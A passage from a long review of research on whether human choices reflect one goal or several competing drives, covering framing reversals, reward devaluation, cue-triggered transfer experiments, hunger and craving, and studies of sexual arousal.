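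Kahneman and Tversky thought that people who reverse their preferences wish they didn't. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by showing participants both versions of the disease problem and asking how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.3 among people who had reversed and 0.1 among the others. Reading arguments for consistency and for the legitimacy of multiple perspectives made almost no difference. Many people who reverse apparently see nothing wrong with it, although they may just be defending their earlier answers.

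### Choosing and rejecting

Another apparent reversal proved much less reliable, though it had seemed to offer even better evidence of separate motives. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked students to decide a custody case between two parents. One was average in most respects. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, as did 55% when asked who should be denied it. These figures should add up to 100%, but they came to 119%.

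Shafir's explanation was that people weigh good features more when choosing and bad features more when rejecting, which could easily be read as evidence of two drives, one for approaching good things and one for avoiding bad things. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people and found an overall effect of −0.01 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.32 in the original. Two problems gave results similar to Shafir's, two gave the opposite, and four showed no effect. In the custody case, the total for the second parent was 101.8%.

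Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the old descriptions no longer meant the same thing. People now rated some of the "average" parent's features, such as average working hours, quite positively. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new versions of the custody case using updated ratings, and the totals for the parent with stronger good and bad features were 128% and 119%.

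Totals above 100% can arise without any change in preferences, because people may make more errors when rejecting than when choosing, as Ganzach (2025) points out in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*. Suppose 70% of people prefer one parent and all of them choose accurately, but errors mean that only 60% keep that parent when asked to reject one. The other 40% reject that parent, so the total is 110%. The two problems that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated seem to fit this pattern. As Ganzach describes them, one lottery offered a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $5, while the other offered a 20% chance of winning $50. The first is worth $58 on average and the second $10, yet about a third of people gave up the first.

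Errors of this kind can bring a preference closer to 50%, but they can't turn a majority into a minority. In one of Shafir and Cheek's new custody cases, 71% awarded custody to the second parent and 57% denied it to the same parent, so random error alone probably doesn't explain that result. Ganzach proposes a preregistered experiment in which the option with stronger good and bad features is less attractive overall. Shafir's explanation predicts that people will favour this option more when choosing than when rejecting, and the error explanation predicts the opposite.

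## Cue experiments with devalued rewards

People in a framing experiment already have meanings and emotional associations for words such as "die". They usually have none for a tone or a coloured light, so an experimenter can control what they learn about it. The experimenter can pair this cue with a reward, then make the reward unwanted and test whether the cue still affects choice.

### Outcome devaluation

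In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat averse to one kind by making it ill after it ate that kind. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered pellets. Rats averse to the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free ones.

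Pressing had never produced a bad pellet, so the rats could not have learned from experience to stop. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on what it produces and how much the subject currently wants the result. During the test, pressing the lever must deliver no pellets, a procedure called extinction. Otherwise the bad pellets could teach the rats to stop.

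*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes the now standard devaluation experiment. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water, eats its fill of one of them, and then chooses between the levers in extinction (with no rewards delivered). It usually presses more for the food it has not just eaten. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, because it would reduce pressing on both levers.

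A habitual action should continue after its reward is devalued. Long training on a single action makes habits more likely, but Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that many rats remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. They also warn against treating all lever pressing that continues after devaluation as habit, because the rat may be checking whether the lever still works or may still want the food a little.

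### The three phases of a transfer experiment

Pavlovian-instrumental transfer is the effect of a cue on an action that the subject never learned in the cue's presence. A typical experiment uses two cues, two actions and two rewards.

| Phase | Sugar water | Food pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Cue training | A tone comes before sugar water, whatever the rat does | A light comes before pellets, whatever the rat does |
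| Action training, with no cues | Pressing a lever earns sugar water | Pulling a chain earns pellets |
| Transfer test, in extinction | The tone plays while the lever and chain are both available | The light comes on while the lever and chain are both available |

Rats usually press the lever more during the tone and pull the chain more during the light. A simple habit can't explain this, because the rats had never pressed the lever while the tone was playing. Something about the sugar water must connect the tone to the lever.

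This matching of cue and action is *outcome-specific transfer*. In *general transfer*, a cue increases work for rewards other than the one it was paired with. In *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans*, Degni, Dalbagno and colleagues (2022) showed general transfer on its own in 38 people who pressed buttons on a virtual slot machine to win snacks. A colour that had been paired with one snack made them press more for two others. The effect was equally large whether or not they had ever worked for the snack paired with the colour.

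The two kinds of transfer depend on different parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and reward learning. Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, review experiments on rats in which damage to the basolateral amygdala disrupted specific transfer and damage to the central nucleus disrupted general transfer. In 2007, Laura Corbit and co-authors found that feeding rats until they were full abolished general transfer but left specific transfer intact. General transfer therefore behaves much as a drive for food should, since the cue makes the animal work harder for any kind of food, but only when the animal is hungry. Specific transfer, by contrast, seems not to depend on wanting the reward.

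### Combining transfer with devaluation

On the single-goal reading, a cue can increase an action's value by making its reward seem more likely:

V(action, cue) = P(reward | action, cue) · u(reward)

Suppose a tone raises the apparent chance that pressing the lever will deliver sugar water from 0.5 to 0.7. The tone adds 2 to the value of pressing if the sugar water is worth 10 to the rat, but only 0.2 if the rat is nearly full and the sugar water is worth 1. If the sugar water is worth nothing, the tone adds nothing, and if it is worth −5, the tone should make the rat press less. A cue that still increases pressing when the reward is worth nothing or less must be acting through something other than the reward's current value.

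Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which hungry rats learned to pull a chain and press a lever for sugar and pellets. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with a toxin. The rats worked less for that food overall, but the cue for it still increased their effort to get it as much as before.

Brain damage can also separate the influence of value from the influence of cues. Mannella and colleagues report that damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, abolishes the devaluation effect, while damage to the surrounding shell does not. In the same experiment, published by Corbit and co-authors in 2001, shell damage abolished transfer and core damage had no marked effect on it. Garofalo and Robbins caution that findings conflict on which area of the nucleus accumbens supports which kind of transfer.

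### People working for unwanted rewards

In *Working for food you don't desire. Cues interfere with goal-directed food-seeking* (2014), Poppy Watson and co-authors trained people to press keys for chocolate and popcorn, then let them eat one of the foods until they were full. Without a cue, participants pressed less for the food they had just eaten. A cue for either food increased pressing for it, whether or not they had just eaten it. In *Failing to pay heed to health warnings in a food-associated environment* (2018), Verhoeven, Watson and de Wit similarly found that health warnings affected what people worked for only when no food cues were present.

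In *Alcohol devaluation has dissociable effects on distinct components of alcohol behaviour* (2018), Rose, Brown and colleagues gave 62 social drinkers a sip of lager, with a bitter substance added for half of them. On each trial, participants then chose between a key that earned points towards alcohol and one that earned points towards a soft drink. Those who had tasted the bitter lager chose alcohol less often and later drank less of it. But a picture of lager made both groups choose alcohol more often, and the effect of the pictures did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.101).

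That result doesn't show that the effects were equal, because an experiment of this size could miss a moderate reduction. It is also unclear how much value the lager had lost, because the drinks participants expected to take home were supposed to be normal, and Rose and colleagues did not record whether participants who had tasted the bitter lager knew this.

Garofalo and Robbins used unpleasant noises in place of food. Thirty-eight volunteers played a space game in which moving a joystick left prevented one loud noise and moving it right prevented another. They also learned which background scenes came before each noise. In the transfer test, they made the movement that matched the scene about 7 percentage points more often than the other one. After extra joystick training the gap was 16 points, and it was 17 when participants had taken off their headsets and could no longer hear any noise.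 Removing the headset is a very complete devaluation, but participants had been told to defend themselves and moving the joystick carried no penalty, so they may have just kept playing the game. Garofalo and Robbins did not check separately that removing the headset had worked as a devaluation.

In *Measuring cue-elicited responding in the context of gaming and online shopping* (Schmid, Schaar and colleagues, 2025), 32 gamers and 31 online shoppers chose between a key for gaming points and a key for shopping points, which they expected to exchange for vouchers. Halfway through the test, the gamers read a message that they had reached the maximum number of gaming points, and the shoppers read the same about shopping points. After that, each press of the key for those points earned nothing and gave up a chance to win the other kind.

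Before the message, a gaming picture multiplied the gamers' odds of pressing the gaming key by about 5 compared with a grey square, and a shopping picture multiplied the shoppers' odds of pressing the shopping key by about 7. After the message, both groups pressed the useless key far less, but the matching pictures still increased their odds of pressing it. People differed widely. Some stopped pressing the useless key, some pressed it less, and others kept pressing it whenever they saw a matching picture.

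If past enjoyment had built a drive, pictures of a person's favourite games should have had a stronger effect than pictures of other games. They did not, although only 23 gamers had a favourite among the games shown. The size of the effect was also not significantly related to the number of symptoms of problem gaming or shopping that participants reported, but few participants had serious problems.

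The choice of baseline can also make a cue seem more powerful than it is. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating*, Chan and Lai (2023) tested 101 people, about half of whom had recurrent binge eating, after they had eaten sweets until they felt full. Cues biased their choices towards the matching food. But this was because participants responded less when they saw a cue for no reward, not because food cues made them respond more. Binge eating made no significant difference, although Chan and Lai had expected one based on the theory that binge eating resembles addiction.

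### Stronger devaluations

*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues that eating to fullness removes only one of several reasons for wanting a food. In its example, someone who is full of popcorn may still enjoy the smell or having something to do. Eder and Dignath add that smokers who have just had a cigarette know they will want another one later. The effects of cues may therefore survive many devaluations because the reward is still worth something.

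Several experiments with more drastic devaluations support this explanation. In a 2010 study by Melissa Allman and co-authors, people learned to earn two imaginary currencies that they could exchange for real money. After the experimenters made one currency worthless, its cue no longer made them work more for it. In an experiment by Eder and Dignath, participants worked for two lemonades, and the experimenters later spoiled one with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink what they earned after each part of the test, the cue for the spoiled lemonade lost its effect. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the effect disappeared in the first part of the test but returned in the second.

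Similarly, pairing sugar water with illness left the cue's effect intact in rats that could refuse to drink, but removed it when experimenters put the sugar water directly into the rats' mouths. The rats that could refuse may have stopped drinking before they had fully learned to dislike it.

These results fit a single goal, but another experiment by Eder and Dignath fits it less well. They made one currency worthless, doubled the value of a second and left a third unchanged. The cue for the worthless currency had less effect than before, as it should if people multiply the chance of a reward by its value. The cue for the doubled currency should then have had more effect, but it did not.

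Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, found that transfer could persist even after a food was made disgusting. Participants learned to press one key for crisps and another for popcorn. The experimenters then coated one of the foods with ground cloves and olive oil and told participants that they would have to eat everything they earned. On a liking scale from 1 to 7, the 50 participants who passed a memory check rated the coated food about 5 points lower on average than the other food.

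Judging from the averages, participants chose the good food on about 74% of trials after a grey rectangle, 93% after a picture of the good food and 61% after a picture of the coated one. The first picture therefore raised the figure by 19 points and the second lowered it by 13, but the difference in the size of these effects was not significant. Seabrooke and colleagues note that this comparison is problematic because participants already chose the good food so often that its picture had little room to increase the figure, while the other picture had plenty of room to reduce it.

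### What participants may infer from the cue

According to the expectancy account of transfer, participants think the cue shows which action is more likely to be rewarded at that moment. A person who sees popcorn on the screen and gets no feedback may reasonably guess that popcorn is available on that trial. During training in the clove experiment, exactly one of the two foods was available on each trial, so a participant who makes this guess has reason to think that the crisps key will earn nothing.

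This matters a lot when participants have to press one of two keys. Suppose that crisps are worth 10 to a participant, that clove-coated popcorn is worth −5, and that each picture makes the participant 95% sure which food is available. The last column of the table uses the logistic choice rule with a precision of 0.2.

| Picture | Value of popcorn key | Value of crisps key | Crisps chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
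| Grey rectangle | 0.5 × −5 = −2.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 82% |
| Popcorn | 0.95 × −5 = −4.75 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 74% |
| Crisps | 0.05 × −5 = −0.25 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 88% |

The popcorn picture lowers the value of both keys, but it lowers the value of the crisps key more, so the participant presses the popcorn key more often. A single goal can therefore produce transfer towards a disgusting food. If the popcorn is only boring, and worth 1 to someone who has eaten their fill of it, the picture can even reverse the preference, making the popcorn key worth 0.95 and the crisps key 0.5.

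This explanation fits the alcohol and clove experiments well, but it can't explain why someone would usually prefer a key whose reward is worthless or worse. It therefore doesn't account for the gamers who pressed the useless key at every gaming picture, unless they had missed or disbelieved the message. It also doesn't explain why a subject would work harder for an unwanted reward when it could do nothing, as the rats could.

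Two further experiments by Seabrooke and colleagues avoided the problem of limited room. In one, each key earned two foods, and the experimenters coated one of each pair with cloves. Each trial showed a good food from one key alongside a coated food from the other. A key's share of presses was about 74 percentage points higher when the screen showed its good food rather than the other key's. In the other experiment, both keys earned the same good food, and each also earned a different coated food. The screen always showed the good food with one of the coated foods, and participants tended to avoid the key that earned that coated food, which changed the share of presses by about 51 percentage points. The foods' current value clearly influenced how these participants responded to the pictures, although only 26 people in each experiment passed the memory check.

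Instructions can change transfer directly. In *The propositional basis of cue-controlled reward seeking*, Seabrooke, Hogarth and Mitchell trained people to earn beer and chocolate points. Pictures of beer and chocolate normally increased choice of the matching reward. When told that the pictures showed which response would not be rewarded, participants chose the other reward. In *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies*, Hogarth, Retzler and colleagues (2014) told smokers and drinkers that a drug cue did not signal a better chance of reward. This abolished the cue's effect, but repeatedly showing the cue without any reward did not.

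In *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions*, Eder and Mitschke (2025) found the same kind of reversal with threats. Participants learned to fight one on-screen monster and flee from another, and learned which landscapes each monster lived in. Normally, a landscape made them choose the response that worked against its monster. In an experiment with 76 people, participants reversed their choices if they had been told that the monsters had adapted and the opposite response now worked.

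These experiments show that beliefs can control transfer, but people may only rely on beliefs when an instruction gives them a reason to. Seabrooke, Wills and colleagues tested this in *Automaticity and cognitive control* by giving participants a demanding memory task at the same time. Ordinary transfer persisted, but the reversal produced by instructions disappeared. This could mean that ordinary transfer needs little thought, which would support the automatic account, or that "press the key that matches the picture" is an easier rule to follow than its opposite, which would be consistent with the belief account.

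In a third experiment with 83 people, Eder and Mitschke found that very dangerous monsters weakened ordinary transfer but not reversed transfer. If the ordinary effect were automatic and the reversed one took thought, stress should also have interfered mainly with the reversed one. Eder and Mitschke conclude that people combine what they have learned about threats and responses into beliefs about what will work.

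People who can't say which cue and which action went with each reward usually show no transfer, which also supports the expectancy account. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who paid too little attention to form a belief may have failed to form an automatic association too.

### Priming an action without wanting its result

A third possibility is that the cue brings the reward to mind, and the thought of the reward triggers the action that used to produce it. Psychologists call this a stimulus-outcome-response chain. The cue evokes a memory of how the reward looks or tastes, but not of how good it is, so the cue still triggers the action after the reward is devalued.

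The thought of popcorn would make a particular movement more likely without making popcorn seem more desirable or more available, so this would be neither a drive nor a belief. Similarly, a tune can make someone start singing a song they dislike.

Priming explains why ordinary transfer often survives devaluation, and why pictures of favourite games worked no better than pictures of other games. It doesn't predict the results of the two-picture experiments. When both keys had earned the good food shown on the screen, and only one had earned the coated food, priming should have favoured the key connected with both pictures, but participants mostly pressed the other one. Rats may rely on priming more than people do. In a similar experiment by Robert Rescorla, pairs of cues for a good and a devalued food did not bias rats towards either action.

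Eder and Dignath argue that cues prime actions by default, and that people suppress this priming when the result would be bad enough to justify the effort. This explains why spoiling a drink removed transfer while doubling a currency's value did not change it, since people have no reason to suppress an action that earns more. They devised the explanation after seeing these results, but it makes the new prediction that even a strongly devalued reward's cue should regain its effect if the test becomes more tiring or difficult.

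An experimenter could distinguish priming from a drive by making each press of the matching key require money or hard work. A cue that only primes a movement should then have little influence, and it should not make people eat more of the food once they have it. A drive for the food should make them willing to spend more money or effort to get it, and should make them eat more. Most transfer experiments with people use key presses that take almost no effort or money, so they can't distinguish the two well.

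### Hot and cold decisions

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel present a model of addiction in which cues can override a person's preferences. The person starts each period in a "cold" state and chooses an activity, such as going to a party, staying at home or entering rehabilitation, which affects the cues they encounter. If the cues are strong enough, the person enters a "hot" state and takes the drug, whatever they would have preferred. Otherwise they use it or abstain as planned.

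Past use makes the hot state more likely. Let s measure how sensitive to cues the person has become. Leaving out the upper and lower limits on s, the value of the person's situation is

W(s) = max { u(a, s) + q · b(s) + δ · [q · W(s + 1) + (1 − q) · W(s − 1)] }

where the maximum is over activities and over plans to use or abstain. Here u is the value of activity a, b is the immediate benefit of the drug, and δ is the weight on the future. The probability of taking the drug, q, is 1 if the person plans to use it. If they plan to abstain, q is the chance that the activity's cues will trigger the hot state, which is zero in rehabilitation.

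Suppose an evening in a bar is worth 5 to someone who plans to abstain, staying at home is worth 1, and taking the drug does 20 in harm, net of its immediate benefit. If the chance of a hot decision to take the drug is 40% in the bar and 5% at home, the bar is worth −3 overall and home is worth 0. The person stays at home because they foresee that cues in the bar might lead them to take the drug.

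Bernheim and Rangel assume that the cold preferences are the person's real ones and that drug use in the hot state is a mistake. They cite evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of pleasure, so that a cue exaggerates them. This resembles the single-goal reading with a false belief, except that knowing the facts does not correct the forecast in time. On the multiple-drives reading, the hot choice would satisfy a real desire that the person's other drives oppose. On either reading, the person would avoid the bar and might pay to keep away from drug cues, so such precautions don't show which reading is right.

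The model also assumes that cues completely determine choices once they pass a threshold. Transfer experiments provide only limited support for this. The picture of clove-coated food changed choices by 13 percentage points on average, and most choices still went to the good food. But the participants were students choosing snacks, and cues may affect someone with a long history of addiction much more strongly.

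## Experiments on hunger, craving and arousal

Hunger, pain and sexual arousal can change what people choose even when no cue has triggered these states. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, calls such states *visceral factors*. They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and change how much a person wants other things. They rise and fall within hours, while tastes usually change slowly. As a visceral factor grows stronger, people attend more to whatever would relieve it, more to the present and less to other people.

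Loewenstein's account includes three claims that are easy to confuse:

- *State dependence:* what people prefer depends on their bodily state. A hungry office worker picks a chocolate bar, and the same worker picks an apple after lunch.
- *Misprediction:* people in one state misjudge what they will want in another. After lunch, the worker doesn't expect to want chocolate later.
- *Acting against judgment:* people do something that they believe, at that moment, is a mistake. The worker eats the chocolate while thinking that the apple would be the better choice.

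Each claim could be true without the others. For example, the worker might foresee the afternoon's hunger perfectly and think chocolate is the right choice for a hungry person. Misprediction is also called the *hot-cold empathy gap*, where "hot" means hungry, craving or aroused and "cold" means calm or satisfied.

### One goal in a changing body

A single goal alone predicts that preferences will depend on bodily state. Food does more for a hungry body than for a full one, so an agent that always wants to stay healthy should prefer food when it is hungry and may prefer something else when it is full. Because hunger changes how much good the food will do, including hunger in the goal is not just a way to make any choice look consistent.

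Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this idea into a model. Their agent learns which actions earn reward, and reward depends on the state of its body. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ*, its set point. The body's overall distance from its set points is

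D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),  with n > m > 1

where H is the list of current levels. If an outcome changes those levels by K, its reward is the resulting reduction in distance:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", but it is one number for the whole body. They prove that if the agent weights the future less than the present, maximizing reward is the same as keeping the body as close as possible to its set points over time.

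Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal can reduce its shortage of either energy or water by one unit.

| Energy shortage | Water shortage | Distance D | Reward from food | Reward from water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.12 | 0.12 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 4.19 | 0.79 |

The animal prefers water when slightly hungry and food when very hungry, although its goal stays the same. Hunger also makes water much less rewarding, even though the animal's thirst is unchanged. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of such competition between needs, including the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. An animal that loses interest in sex when hungry may therefore have one goal rather than a hunger drive stronger than its sex drive.

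The model can also explain some effects of cues. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but in one experiment the drop shrank over eight days of injections that always followed the same cue. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the model, the agent learns to warm itself when it meets the cue because this keeps its temperature closer to the set point.

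An agent with this goal can still want things that do its body no good. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate the benefit of food and water from taste and smell, before digestion. Saccharin has no calories, but its sweetness leads the animal to overestimate how much it will help. The same assumption explains why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. In both cases, the animal would have a mistaken belief about how to reach a fixed goal. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to drug use.

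### Snacks chosen a week ahead

An agent with one goal should make the same plans whether it is hungry or full. If it knows that it will be hungry next Tuesday afternoon, it should choose a snack that will suit it then, however hungry it is today. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this with 200 employees in Amsterdam, in four groups of 50. Each employee chose a free snack, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps, to receive a week later at a stated time of day. When the experimenters returned, they let everyone choose again.

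Participants made both choices either right after lunch, when most people are full, or late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. The table shows the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the rates at which people changed their minds.

| State when choosing ahead | State when the snack arrived | Unhealthy, chosen ahead | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
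|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 54% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People planned for their future hunger. Expecting to be hungry when the snack arrived raised advance choices of unhealthy snacks by about 31 percentage points on average. But being hungry when they chose also raised those choices by about 21 points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived a week later.

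A simple formula for this error treats the predicted value of a snack as a mixture of its value in the two states:

Predicted value = (1 − α) · U(x, later state) + α · U(x, current state)

If α is 0, people predict perfectly, and if α is 1, they assume they will always feel as they do now. The two effects in the snack experiment suggest that α was roughly 0.4.

On this explanation, hunger gave people a false belief about what they would want next week, which fits the single-goal reading. A supporter of multiple drives could reply that hunger made chocolate more attractive at the moment of choosing, whatever people believed about next week. A yoked design could help distinguish these explanations. Hungry and full people would predict how much they would enjoy each snack in a week, and a second group, all full, would use those predictions to choose for them. If the choices made for the hungry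 and full people showed the same 21-point gap, false predictions would be enough to explain it.

Among people who were full both when they chose in advance and on the day a week later, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this change to the extra weight that people give to immediate pleasure. They do not count it as an empathy gap, because these people could have predicted their later state just by noticing how they felt when they first chose.

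In one example, a healthy snack is worth 25 at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 at both times. A person who halves the value of everything that isn't immediate values the healthy snack at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150, and so prefers the unhealthy one. If both snacks are still a week away, the person halves all the values, which makes the healthy snack worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. The preference therefore reverses as the snacks get closer, with no change in hunger or beliefs. A single rule for discounting delayed rewards produces the same choices that one could also describe as a drive for pleasure overcoming a concern for health.

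The time of day may have mattered for reasons other than hunger. Someone who is tired at half past four may want sugar and expect to want it at the same time next week.

Hunger might also change choices by drawing attention to food, which would be another single-goal explanation, but the evidence for this is doubtful. In *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues*, Neal, Pepper and colleagues (2023) twice failed to replicate a finding that food pictures distract hungry people more. However, the task may mainly measure how much a picture physically stands out, so hunger could still affect attention in other ways.

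### Misprediction after long experience

People can mispredict even a state they have often been in. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Gary Badger and co-authors that shows this. The participants were 13 people addicted to heroin who had stopped using it and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute. Over eight weeks, they made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, both to be received five days later. Their next regular dose would be overdue by then, so they could expect to be craving.

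Participants placed a median value of $35 on an extra dose in five days when they chose just after a dose, and $60 when they chose just before one, while craving. They valued an extra dose available immediately at a median of $75 while craving. Ordinary impatience could explain the difference between $60 and $75, but the difference between $35 and $60 is harder to explain, because the reward and the expected state at delivery were the same. Strong craving today might be evidence of strong craving in five days, but people on a regular dosing schedule should already have known roughly what to expect. The sample was very small, at thirteen people, and the figures are medians.

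Loewenstein describes a similar pattern in childbirth. In a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, most of the pregnant women said beforehand that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, and most of them changed their minds after labour began, including women who had given birth before. Christensen-Szalanski explained this by the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits. Loewenstein objects that if that were right, some women would have changed their minds shortly before labour, and none did.

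These cases are a problem for the homeostatic model, whose agent learns from experience how rewarding an outcome is in each bodily state. After years of craving, it should predict the value of a dose accurately. Supporters of the single-goal reading have to add that people remember this kind of experience poorly, and there is some evidence that they do. When Stephen Morley asked people in 1993 to recall a painful event, 59% could remember something of what the pain was like, but nobody felt it again. People may remember that they were in agony without remembering how badly they wanted it to stop.

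People also misjudge bodily states when no future choice is involved. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that people who were not tired underestimated how much fatigue had influenced past behaviour, including their own. In *More Than Skin Deep*, people who were outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water did the same for thirst. Both effects disappeared when the others held opposing political views. A drive for water does little to explain estimates of a stranger's thirst, so these results suggest that bodily states change beliefs. This makes it more plausible that beliefs also explain the snack and buprenorphine results. Misprediction is therefore weak evidence for multiple drives, even when it persists after long experience.

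### Sexual arousal

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked 35 male students to answer questions privately on a laptop. Some answered only in their ordinary state, but 24 answered twice, at least a day apart, once in their ordinary state and once while aroused by masturbation. They answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes").

When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, participants averaged 88 in the ordinary state and 69 during arousal. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, their average rose from 20 to 45. But their knowledge of the risks hardly changed. They averaged 92 in both states when asked whether a woman can still get pregnant if the man withdraws before ejaculating. On whether a good friend could give them a sexually transmitted disease, they averaged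 86 in the ordinary state and 89 during arousal.

This is evidence against the idea that arousal made the men forget the dangers. But they could have known that infection was possible and still misjudged how likely it was, and Ariely and Loewenstein cite earlier research in which sexual motivation distorted such estimates. A single goal could also explain the change without any false belief. If an aroused person values sex more, they may accept a risk that they would otherwise refuse.

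The experiment is weaker evidence that the men mispredicted how arousal would affect them. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that the men had little insight into this, but they did not observe what the men did, so they could not check which answers were more accurate. The aroused men may also have been more willing to admit to things. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the effect was about as large for questions that were not embarrassing.

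The aroused men may also have answered carelessly. Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that on questions where arousal should raise the answer, the average was 36 in the ordinary state and 53 during arousal, and that random answers would give an average close to 53. In two laboratory experiments, they played either erotic or neutral stories to 84 and 86 students of both sexes. Erotic stories raised answers to sexual questions by 0.94 and 0.48 standard deviations for men and by 0.51 and 0.67 for women. Careless answering should also have raised answers to questions about other socially disapproved behaviour, but the erotic stories did not raise them.

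These results exclude 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second who either were not aroused by the erotic stories or reported arousal after the neutral ones. With everyone included, the effect in the second experiment was no longer significant (p = 0.11). The exclusions could also have biased the comparison, since people who become aroused by a recorded story in a laboratory may be less inhibited to begin with. Imhoff and Schmidt note that some earlier experiments found no clear overall effect of arousal. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that compared sexual arousal with anger, amusement and a neutral state, found a smaller effect on sexual decisions than Ariely and Loewenstein had reported.

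### Choices unrelated to the need

Kim and Zauberman (2013) report that sexual cues make people more impatient for money. The homeostatic model allows one need to reduce the value of outcomes that serve another, but it doesn't explain this effect. Loewenstein expected no such effect from hunger, as long as the money couldn't buy food. Kim and Zauberman attribute the impatience to a change in how people perceive future time. If a month seems longer to someone who is aroused, they will want more money for waiting a month. This is a change in a belief about the delay, so the homeostatic model would need an addition to explain it, but the single-goal reading would not.

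Ariely and Loewenstein's participants also tended to be more short-sighted and more willing to take risks with hypothetical money when they were aroused. Imhoff and Schmidt suggest that the procedure may have tired these men, since they had to switch between photographs, an arousal meter and the questions while staying aroused. Imhoff and Schmidt's own participants only had to listen and answer, and showed no effect outside sexual matters.

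A sex drive should favour sexual outcomes, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour $20 today over $30 next month, so effects on unrelated choices would not be good evidence for drives. A sex drive would produce the narrow effect that Imhoff and Schmidt found, but so would a single goal for which sex is worth more during arousal.

### Acting against one's own judgment

Loewenstein proposes that as a visceral factor becomes more intense, people's choices depart further from what they themselves consider desirable. For example, a slightly sleepy person can sensibly decide to go home early, but a very sleepy driver may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Loewenstein also cites a case from the addiction researcher Avram Goldstein, in which a former heroin user felt an irresistible craving after a long period of abstinence and rushed out to find the drug, even though he knew at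 the time that it would be disastrous.

If that description is accurate, it is better evidence for multiple drives than state dependence or misprediction is. An agent with one goal may want different things when hungry, and may mispredict what it will want, but it should still choose whatever it currently thinks is best. If it knowingly chooses a worse option, something other than that judgment must have controlled the choice. Habit is an unlikely explanation here, because leaving the house and finding heroin requires flexible planning.

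Most of the evidence consists of stories like this one, which people usually tell afterwards, and someone who regrets a relapse has a reason to remember having known better. In the experiments on snacks, buprenorphine and arousal, researchers did not ask people, as they chose, which option they thought best. Of the 37 employees who were full both times and had planned to eat fruit, 62% switched to an unhealthy snack, but they may have decided that one chocolate bar would do no harm.

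A better experiment would ask hungry people which snack would be best for them overall, taking their hunger into account, and then let them choose. If they often took a snack they had just called worse, their choices would be hard to explain with a single goal. Asking the question might change their choices by reminding them of their health, so a comparison group should choose without being asked.

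Walter Mischel's experiments on children come fairly close to such a test. The children could have a less attractive prize at once or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return. They found it harder to wait when either prize was in front of them, but easier when they saw a photograph of the better prize. The real prize and the photograph both reminded the children of what they would gain by waiting, so a difference in beliefs is an unlikely explanation. Loewenstein's explanation is that the real prize aroused their appetite and the photograph did not. But the children also waited longer when the experimenters told them to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs, which could have reduced their appetite or directed their attention away from the taste.

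## Brain imaging and lesion studies of framing

A brain scan taken during a choice might provide more direct evidence of two drives in conflict than a person's memory of a craving overpowering their judgment. The best-known attempt to find such evidence used gain and loss framing.

### The keep-or-lose task

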